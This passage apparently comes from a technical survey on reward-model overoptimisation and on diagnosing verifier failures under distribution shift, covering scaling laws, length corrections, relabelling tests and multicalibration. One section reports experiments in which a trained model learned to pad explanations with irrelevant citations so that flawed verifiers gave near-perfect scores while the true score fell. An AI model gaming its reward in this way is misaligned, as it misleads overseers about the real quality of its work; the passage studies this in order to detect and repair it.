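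The reinforcement learning results don't rule out either explanation. Except in one experiment on the KL penalty, these runs had no explicit KL penalty, so there is no reason to expect them to reach the exact optimum. The policy moved much further from the starting model than best-of-N did for a similar amount of optimisation. Some of that extra distance may come from changes among outputs with the same score, but Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can move in directions that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score.

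They also plotted the gold score against the proxy score. The two methods looked more alike this way, but reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the scores and later peaked at a higher gold score. The curves compare averages, so this difference doesn't show that a score meant something different under each method. In the band example, best of 4 has an average score of 0.80 and is 66% correct. The KL-penalised optimum with the same average score is 59% correct, because it puts more outputs in both the low and high bands. A better test would compare gold scores between the methods for outputs with the same prompt and proxy score.

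Gao and colleagues suggest two reasons why the proxy misleads. The first is noise. If the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected gold score is a rising straight line:

```
slope = Var(gold) / ( Var(gold) + Var(noise) )
```

If the gold score and the proxy's noise have equal variance, an output that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is, on average, 1 point above average on the gold score. Noise of this kind makes progress look larger on the proxy than it is, but it can't make the gold score fall.

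They attribute the fall mainly to optimisation pushing outputs outside the proxy's training data, where the proxy tracks the gold score less closely. That explanation fits both mechanisms. The bad outputs might always have had high scores but been too rare to matter, or training might have changed which outputs get high scores.

A more recent study asks how much the number of labels limits the gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the true scores of outputs as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that no method can raise the average true score by more than:

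```
σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )
```

K is the cap on the KL divergence, M is the number of labelled comparisons, and p is the share of outputs relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the second term, allowing more optimisation doesn't raise the limit. Adding labels does raise it, but slowly, because going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 increases √(log M) by only about a quarter.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They collected 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and up to 300,000 comparisons. The results closely fitted a curve in which gains grow with the square root of log M (R² between 97% and 99%). They optimised by best-of-N and by tilting the policy towards high scores within a KL limit. In their ideal forms, both methods reweight outputs by score alone, so these experiments show how far selection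 can go with a limited proxy, but not what happens when training changes the outputs that share a score.

### Training against an exact oracle

A gold reward model is itself learned and has its own flaws. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a task in which a program computes the true score exactly. A language model with 4 billion parameters has to explain why an access policy allowed or blocked a request, citing the features that mattered, such as the user's role. Requests have ten features, with only 124,416 possible combinations of values, so the program can find every smallest set of features that settles the decision. The true score rises when an explanation cites features from those sets and falls when it cites others.

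Arunkumar and colleagues trained the same starting model for 150 steps in separate runs, against either the exact score or a verifier with one flaw. In the table, the true score comes from 96 held-out cases, on which the starting model scored 0.731 in every comparison. The verifier's score comes from the end of training. Cells with two numbers show results from two runs.

| Training verifier | Flaw | True score at end | Verifier's own score |
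|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 | 0.932, 0.887 |
| Language model judge | May misread which features an explanation cites | 0.865 | 1.000 |
| Outdated policy | Lacks one rule | 0.875, 0.840 | 0.619, 0.458 |
| Coarse features | Confuses related features | 0.844, 0.806 | 0.961, 0.975 |
| 5% noise | Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.821 | 0.814 |
| 15% noise | Misreads 15% at random | 0.678, 0.648 | 0.515, 0.346 |
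| 30% noise | Misreads 30% at random | 0.641 | 0.456 |
| Decision only | Ignores the cited features | 0.714 | 1.000 |
| Recall only | Ignores irrelevant citations | 0.692 | 1.000 |
| Sufficiency | Asks only whether the cited features are enough | 0.667, 0.639 | 1.000, 0.988 |

The last two columns come from different cases, so small gaps between them mean little. Even the exact verifier has a gap of 0.094 in its first run. On the held-out cases, the first sufficiency run had a score of 0.940 from its own verifier and a true score of 0.667. For the recall-only run, these scores were 0.974 and 0.692.

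The level of the verifier's score was a poor guide to the true score. The outdated-policy verifier gave its second run only 0.458, although the true score had risen from 0.731 to 0.840. This verifier was often wrong about how good an explanation was but rarely wrong about which of two was better, and the training method compares outputs with each other.

The sufficiency and recall-only verifiers didn't penalise irrelevant citations, and the model learned to pad its explanations with them. In the two sufficiency runs, the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6. In the recall-only run, it rose from 6.1 to 7.4.

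This suggests that training changed the mix of outputs, but doesn't prove that the meaning of a score changed. If the starting model already padded some explanations, selection by score would have made such explanations more common. The published results are mostly averages, which don't show how true scores changed among outputs that the verifier scored the same. Arunkumar and colleagues recorded both scores for every training output, so they could make that comparison.

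The runs with random errors are harder to explain by selection alone. In a test before training, the verifier with 15% noise scored the worse of two explanations higher only about 14% of the time. Selecting by its score should therefore have raised the true score, but the true score fell in both runs. With an earlier training recipe that took larger steps and didn't limit the size of updates, the true score ended at just 0.083 at the same noise level. The exact optimum depends only on the starting model, the scores and the penalty, so the training process probably caused some of the decline. But the test used fixed explanations, so it can't rule out that the verifier ranked outputs badly in particular cases.

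The direction of the sufficiency result replicated more consistently than its size. In ten further runs on other software, with two models and various settings, the true score always ended below that of a matching run with the exact verifier. The difference exceeded two standard errors in seven runs. But the difference ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally, and Arunkumar and colleagues could not explain why.

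### A length correction that passed its audit

Developers sometimes correct a flaw in a score, such as a preference for long answers. Lamparth and colleagues show how a correction can work on the data used to check it but fail when the corrected score is used to select outputs.

One correction they tested fits a smooth curve to the relation between score and length across all prompts, then subtracts the curve from the score. Suppose a factual question gets answers of 100 and 200 words, which both score 1, while a request for an essay gets answers of 500 and 600 words, which both score 5. A straight line fitted to all four scores rises by 0.94 points per 100 words, even though length makes no difference within either prompt. Subtracting the line removes the overall correlation with length, but it also puts the longer answer to each prompt 0.94 points below the shorter one. Best-of-N compares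 only answers to the same prompt, so it would now pick the shorter answer for both prompts.

Lamparth and colleagues applied this kind of correction to five reward models, each picking the best of 64 responses. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the average strength of the overall correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. The correlation within prompts did not follow the same pattern. The win rate in the table compares responses picked with and without the correction, adjusting for length.

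| Reward model | Correlation within prompts, before | After | Win rate of corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.168 | 0.048 | 50.4% |
| Allen Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2% |

For three of the four newer reward models, the correlation within prompts was stronger after the correction. The win rate was reliably below 50% for two models and reliably above 50% for two others, so the stronger correlation doesn't mean all three chose worse responses.

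The grade-school maths problems of Cobbe and colleagues have fixed answers. On these problems, the correlation within prompts grew for all four newer models, but accuracy changed by at most 0.6 points for three of them. It fell from 71.5% to 67.9% for the fourth.

Each reward model chose from a fixed set of responses, so selection couldn't change how often responses with a given score were correct within a prompt. The correction changed the scores, so responses that once shared a score might no longer share one. Lamparth and colleagues don't report how often responses with each score were correct, so their results don't show where on the scale the losses came from, but they do show that a relation measured across prompts can be the wrong one to correct.

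A different correction worked better. It uses long and short responses to the same prompt to find a direction associated with length in the reward model's internal activations, then removes that direction. On AlpacaEval, this brought the correlation within prompts closer to zero for all five models and raised the win rate above 50% for four, but the Allen model's win rate fell to 46.2%.

Correcting for length during training can also fail. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a policy without a separate reward model. A length correction changed the trade-off between win rate and distance from the starting model, but it did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

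Lamparth and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, subtracting a length penalty from its reward. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions barely changed. On TriviaQA, which requires written answers, accuracy fell from 56% to 41%. With only four runs per setting, the 95% interval for the 41% figure is 29% to 52%. The model also became slightly more confident in its answers.

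This experiment doesn't separate the two mechanisms either, because it doesn't compare correctness at a fixed reward. But the trivia questions were used only for testing, and the reward model never selected among the answers to them. Accuracy on them fell because training had changed the generator, which best-of-N selection leaves fixed.

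## How to tell the two shifts apart and what each repair assumes

Suppose 90% of the outputs that a verifier scored about 0.9 used to be correct, but only 60% are with a new generator. The grading standard may have changed, or the verifier may rely on a proxy feature that the new generator's mistakes also have. Labelling new outputs can't show which explanation is right, because the standard and the generator may have changed at the same time.

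### The crossed relabelling test

The developer can separate the two explanations by taking old and new outputs that score about 0.9 and judging both sets under the old and new standards. With an automatic checker, the old standard is the old version of the program. With human graders, it is the old instructions and, if possible, the old graders.

| Outputs and standard | Only the standard changed | Only the generator changed |
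|---|---|---|
| Old outputs, old standard | 90% | 90% |
| Old outputs, current standard | 60% | 90% |
| New outputs, old standard | 90% | 60% |
| New outputs, current standard | 60% | 60% |

If identical outputs get different labels, the labelling rule has changed. If they get the same labels but the share of correct outputs among those scored 0.9 still differs between the generators, the problem is in the verifier's representation. Both generators should answer the same problems, because a different mix of problems can also change that share.

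Relabelling only the old outputs can miss a change in the grading standard. Suppose graders have started to require units, which the old generator nearly always gave and the new one often omits. Going from the old standard to the current one, the old outputs' score might drop only from 90% to 89%, while the new outputs' score drops from 88% to 60%.

Human labels also change by chance. If a rater pool approves an output with a fixed probability q and the two votes are independent, approval followed by rejection has the same probability, q(1 − q), as rejection followed by approval. Under a fixed rule, changes in the two directions should therefore roughly balance. If 32 of 100 labels went from approval to rejection and 2 went the other way, chance would be a poor explanation. This comparison works only if the developer picks outputs by score and not by their old label, since previously approved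 outputs can only lose approvals. With a deterministic checker, a single changed verdict on an identical output shows that the checker or its environment has changed.

A gap as large as that between 0.6 and 0.9 is easy to detect. With 200 audited outputs, 100 from each generator, the standard error of the difference is 5.7 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about 19 to 41 points. Even 20 outputs would usually be enough to tell whether a known rate of 90% had fallen to 60%. A developer could conclude that the rate had fallen if 15 or fewer of the 20 were correct. This rule would give the wrong answer about 4% of the time if the rate was still 90%, and about 5% of the time if it was 60%.

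Detecting smaller changes takes far more labels. To detect a fall from 90% to 85% four times out of five, the developer would need to label nearly 700 outputs from each generator. A random sample of 200 outputs from all scores may also include only a few scored near 0.9.

The test has two weaknesses with human graders. Because of criteria drift, people who have seen the new outputs may be unable to apply the old standard faithfully. Graders may also approve the same wrong answers under both standards, and only a more thorough check of correctness would expose those errors.

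*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) proposes a less demanding first check for a language model acting as judge. The developer labels some outputs from each new policy and tests whether the labels differ on average from predictions based on the judge's scores. If they do, the developer should recalibrate or make no claim about the policy's absolute quality. In the neatness example, the average prediction is 86.5% and the true rate is 58%, a gap that 200 random labels would measure to within about 7 points. But this check can't distinguish a new standard from a bad representation, and opposite errors can cancel in the average.

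### Splitting a fall in accuracy

A developer may also want to know how much each kind of shift contributed to a verifier's errors. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split the change into three parts. Let R₀(x) and R₁(x) be a model's average loss on input x under the old and new labelling rules. Nobody can compare these at inputs that occur in only one dataset, so Cai and colleagues define a shared distribution, M, which favours inputs that are common in both:

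```
M(x)  ∝  P₀(x) · P₁(x) / ( P₀(x) + P₁(x) )

E₁[R₁] − E₀[R₀]  =    ( E_M[R₀] − E₀[R₀] )     shared inputs are harder than old ones
                    + E_M[ R₁ − R₀ ]           the labelling rule changed
                    + ( E₁[R₁] − E_M[R₁] )     new inputs are harder than shared ones
```

In the neatness example, the verifier accepts neat solutions and rejects messy ones, and its error rises from 15% to 39%. How this increase splits between the two shifts depends on whether the analysis uses the full input or only neatness. The figures are rounded and in percentage points.

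| Part | Full input | Neatness only |
|---|---|---|
| Shared inputs harder than old ones | 0.6 | −3.8 |
| Change in the labelling rule | 0 | 26.3 |
| New inputs harder than shared ones | 23.4 | 1.4 |
| Total | 24 | 24 |

When the analysis uses the full input, nearly all the extra errors come from neat mistakes, which were rare in the old data. The same errors count as a change in the rule if the analysis uses only neatness. A large middle term could therefore mean that the features in the analysis leave out something that determines correctness, so it doesn't show that the graders changed.

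Cai and colleagues estimate the three parts by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and using its probabilities to reweight both datasets towards M. The method needs labels from both generators, but fewer than training a new model would.

Their experiments with census data show how the parts can guide a repair. A model trained to predict employment in West Virginia was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. They had left out education, which differs between the two states, and the analysis correctly attributed much of the fall to a change in the rule. Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. In another test, they trained only on people aged 25 or under, and the fall came mainly from inputs that were rare or absent in training. Data on all ages raised accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%. When young people were merely overrepresented, reweighting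 the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

Cai and colleagues built these shifts themselves, so they could check the answers. Text from two language models is harder to handle, because a classifier may identify the generator so easily that little data is left for M. The developer would then have to use a coarser representation, which can make covariate shift look like concept shift.

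### Two discriminators

Federici and colleagues' concept-shift term, I(Y;T|X), measures how much the label reveals about which dataset an example came from once the input is known. Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, estimates it with two classifiers that predict the dataset, one from the input alone and the other from the input and the label. The estimate is the difference between their average log losses on held-out examples.

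With only neatness as input, the best classifier has a loss of 0.795 bits without a label for which distribution each input came from, and 0.737 with it. The difference, about 0.057 bits, is the latent concept shift. With the full input, both losses would be 0.737 and the difference would be zero, as it is under any pure covariate shift. Oda proves that if the inputs have the same distribution and the verdicts are deterministic, the value in bits equals the share of inputs whose verdicts changed, so a new checker that reversed 10% of verdicts would give 0.1 bits.

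Oda's example of a changed annotation guideline uses Covertype, a dataset of forest types. Swapping two easily confused classes in a region with 22% of the data left the inputs unchanged, so no monitor of inputs could have detected it. The two classifiers detected the swap at nine standard deviations. They did less well on CIFAR-10H, a set of small pictures with labels from many people, where they detected a deliberate corruption of 10% of the labels, but any real differences between groups of annotators, such as fast and slow ones, were too small to detect. Oda treats this as a limit on the method's sensitivity and doesn't conclude that the groups labelled alike.

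A low value can also come from missing overlap. With two equally large datasets, the value in bits can't exceed 1 − I(X;T). If the text alone almost always identifies the generator, I(X;T) might be 0.95 bits, so the value can't exceed 0.05 bits however much the rule changes. Oda recommends deferring the decision in such cases.

High readings are a bigger problem for verifiers. Oda proves that a poor input-only classifier can inflate the reading by as much as its excess loss, and constructs a case where the reading is 0.034 bits although the rule has not changed. A more flexible classifier removes this false signal. But with long proofs, there may be no available classifier that can tell from the text whether a proof is valid. The label then supplies information that the text contains but the classifier could not extract, so the reading can be positive even though the correctness of every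 proof is fixed.

Relabelling avoids both problems. The developer can split the old outputs at random, label one half under the old standard and the other under the current one, and train the classifiers to guess which standard produced the label. Both halves then have the same input distribution, so only a change in the rule should help the classifiers guess. Oda warns against putting the same input in both halves, because a classifier can memorise it. Relabelling takes many more labels than a simple audit. One of Oda's synthetic tests, with between 8 and 512 features, used 6,000 examples from each side.

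### Concept shift without overlap

Chen and Xia object that the usual measure of concept shift has no definite value without overlap. For example, suppose 20% of a new generator's solutions are computer programs, 70% of those programs are correct, and the old generator wrote no programs. The old data are consistent with any old rate of correctness for programs, from 0% to 100%. Even if nothing else changed, the average gap between the old and new rules could be anything from 0 to 14 percentage points.

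Chen and Xia replace this measure with one based on optimal transport. Their method pairs old inputs with new ones so that the total distance within pairs is small, with a penalty that makes the pairing unique. It then averages the difference between the two inputs' label distributions over all pairs. This average is always defined, and the developer can estimate it from labelled samples from both generators.

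For checkable answers, though, the new measure can count a change in outputs as a change in the rule. If an old generator always gives 408 as the product of 17 and 24, and a new one always gives 409, the method must pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. The measured concept shift is then 1, the maximum for binary labels, although the rules of arithmetic have not changed.

The objection applies fully only when nothing remains of the old rule except the old data. If the old checker still exists, the developer can run it on the programs to get the labels it would have assigned. This is a strong reason to keep old checkers and grading instructions after replacing them.

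### Reweighting and new labels

Importance weighting on the full input needs only old labels and either the new outputs or both generators' probabilities. It assumes a fixed labelling rule, overlap between the old and new inputs, and accurate weights. A few huge weights can dominate the result, so people often cap them. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), an audit of methods for recalibrating language-model judges in new domains, caps them at the 95th percentile.

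Such a cap can reduce the weight of the examples that matter most. In the neatness example, the five neat mistakes are the only old solutions with a weight of 7.6. Capping that weight at 1.27, the weight of neat correct solutions, and rescaling the weights to add up to 100 would move the estimated share correct from the true value of 58% to 85%, which is nearly as wrong as weighting by neatness alone.

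Labelling the new generator's outputs doesn't require them to overlap with the old generator's, and the labels reflect the current standard for correctness, but graders must be able to tell whether the new outputs are correct. A small random sample is enough to recalibrate a score, but teaching a verifier to distinguish good outputs from bad ones with the same score takes many labelled mistakes.

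Even a correction that looks standard depends on where its calibration labels come from. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) simulates a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. Half of the 1,000 test answers are correct, while the share correct among the 200 calibration answers varies from 25% to 75%. The judge's two rates stay fixed, so the simulation tests a change in the base rate but not what happens when mistakes become harder to spot.

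If the judge rejected only 50% of a new generator's wrong answers, a correction based on the old rates would estimate that 67% of the answers are correct, when the true figure is still 50%. The error comes from assuming label shift, and more labels from the old generator would not fix it.

New labels also go out of date when the generator changes again. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) studies this continuing problem and measures separately how well judges evaluate outputs from later generators and from earlier ones. A developer who still serves an older model needs to check both, since retraining a verifier on the newest outputs could make it worse at judging older ones.

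### Making the generators look alike

Another approach trains a representation Z to have the same distribution under both generators. It needs labels only from the old generator, but it assumes that outputs with the same Z are equally likely to be correct whichever generator produced them. That assumption failed when Z recorded only whether the word count was even. Federici and colleagues also warn that making Z independent of the source may increase latent concept shift.

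In the neatness example, a network that recognised each generator's style could split that generator's solutions at their median neatness, giving each value of Z to half of them. Among the neater half, the share correct would fall from 90% for the old generator to 60% for the new one. Among the rest, it would rise from 20% to 56%, assuming that small differences in neatness among the new generator's neat solutions are unrelated to correctness. The distribution of Z would be the same for both generators, but latent concept shift would increase from 0.057 to 0.097 bits.

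Cai and colleagues found the same trade-off when they compared ordinary training with DANN, a widely used method of this kind, on real satellite images. The training images dated from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later. DANN reduced the loss due to changes in the distribution of the representation, but the loss due to changes in what the representation implied about the label was much larger. Overall, DANN did no better than ordinary training on the later images.

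### Multicalibration

A calibrated verifier can be too generous to algebraic solutions and too harsh on arithmetic ones, provided the errors cancel. Multicalibration rules this out by requiring calibration within many overlapping groups at once. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, write the condition on a predictor f as:

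```
E[ ( Y − f(X) ) · h(X)  |  f(X) ] = 0      for every h in a chosen set H
```

The function h can be 1 inside a group and 0 outside it, or it can give each input a different weight. That second use connects multicalibration to covariate shift. Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, use a weaker condition that requires the predictions to be right on average for each h, to within a small error α. If the labelling rule is fixed and w is the importance weight for a new population, then for any h in the set:

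```
E₁[ Y − f(X) ] = E₀[ w(X) · (Y − f(X)) ]

               = E₀[ h(X) · (Y − f(X)) ]  +  E₀[ (w(X) − h(X)) · (Y − f(X)) ]
```

The first term in the last line is at most α in size, and the second is at most the average distance between w and h. If the chosen set includes a function close to w, the average prediction will be nearly right for the new population, even though w was unknown during training. Kim and colleagues call this "universal adaptability", and prove that one such predictor does nearly as well in each new population as importance weighting fitted to that population.

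One test compared four ways of using one US health survey to estimate 15-year mortality in another. The true rate in the second survey was 17.6%. Carrying over the first survey's average gave an error of 10.1 percentage points, and importance weighting reduced this to 2.4. An ordinary random forest was off by 1.1 points, and a multicalibrated one by 0.5. For people aged 18 to 24, however, the multicalibrated forest was off by 1.8 points, while importance weighting had almost no error.

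How well this carries over to verifiers depends on the groups. The neatness verifier is already calibrated for neat and messy solutions, yet it overestimates the new generator's accuracy by 28.5 points. Suppose the developer adds a group for solutions that skip a step, and all 5 of the old generator's neat mistakes and 5 of its 45 correct neat solutions belong to it. The verifier would then predict 50% for neat solutions that skip a step and 100% for other neat ones. If the new generator's correct neat solutions skip steps as often as the old one's, and its neat mistakes always do, the average prediction falls from 86.5% to 74%. That is still 16 points too high, because most of the new solutions that skip a step are wrong.

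*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies multicalibration to language-model judges and addresses the same limit. Calibration methods for text use a learned representation, but biases concern properties of the text itself. The paper proves that calibrating on the representation controls such a bias if the representation has enough information to recover the pattern of errors. Calibrating on a group of "subtly invalid proofs" would be ideal, but a judge that could recognise those proofs would have little need for recalibration.

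*Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) gives conditions under which multicalibration itself, and not only a correct average, carries over to a new distribution under covariate shift.

These results all assume that the labelling rule stays fixed. Wu and colleagues extend the idea to concept shift by letting h depend on the label as well as the input. The set of functions must then include the ratio of new to old joint probabilities for every distribution of interest, and estimating these ratios generally requires labels from each distribution. There may also be no suitable predictor except a trivial one. In practice, a developer with labels from five generators would look for a score that is calibrated on all five. That score would stay calibrated on any mixture of them, but it may be miscalibrated on a sixth generator.

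### Coverage bounds

Coverage bounds limit how wrong a reward model can be on a new policy, given its error in training. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* compares the policy's average learned reward with its average true reward, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

```
| gap |  ≤  C · √( mean squared error in training ),      C = √( E₀[ w² ] )
```

For the neatness verifier, C is 1.9 and the square root of the training error is 0.35, so the gap can't exceed 0.67. The true gap is 0.285, so the bound holds but is too loose to be a useful estimate.

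The bound can become meaningless when the new policy favors outputs that were rare in training. If half of its outputs are in a style that made up one in a million training outputs, C is about 500. For a reward model with a typical training error of 0.01, the bound would then be 5, even though the largest possible gap is 1.

Adding some of the new policy's outputs to the training data fixes this quickly. If they make up 10% of the data, no weight can exceed 10, so C can't exceed √10, or about 3.2. The same training error of 0.01, now measured on the mixture, then guarantees a gap of at most 0.032. The paper also bounds C by the product of two factors, one for new prompts and one for new responses. Comparing them can indicate whether the prompts or the responses need more labels.

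The bound assumes one fixed true reward, so it can't protect against a change in what raters want. It also uses the squared error relative to that true reward, which pairwise comparisons usually don't reveal. A developer can use a high C as a warning that the policy has moved too far from the labelled data, but a low C doesn't guarantee that the reward model is right.

### Matching the repair to the cause

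Several of these failures can occur together, so a developer may need more than one row of the table.

| Cause of failure | Test | Repair | What the repair needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checker or grading standard changed | Judge identical outputs under both standards | Relabel stored outputs and retrain | Stored outputs that cover what the new generator writes |
| The mix of raters changed | Compare labels within each type of rater | Reweight the labels by type of rater | A record of who rated what |
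| The verifier relies on a proxy feature | Compare correctness at the same score across generators, under one standard | Retrain on labelled mistakes from the new generator | Features that can separate right from wrong |
| Once-rare outputs became common | Look for large importance weights on the full input | Reweight the old labels, or label more of these outputs | For reweighting, a fixed rule and enough old examples |
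| The new generator writes outputs the old one never did | Look for new outputs with no old counterpart | Label the new outputs | Graders or checkers that can judge them |
| Graders approve wrong answers | Recheck a sample with more time or better tests | Replace the approvals with better labels | An independent way to establish correctness |
| One score summarises conflicting preferences | Check whether the ranking changes while choices between identical pairs don't | Refit for the new mix, or model pairs directly | Stable preferences and data on the relevant pairs |
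| Training changed what a score means | Compare correctness at the same problem and score before and after training | Label outputs during training and update the verifier | New labels as the policy changes |
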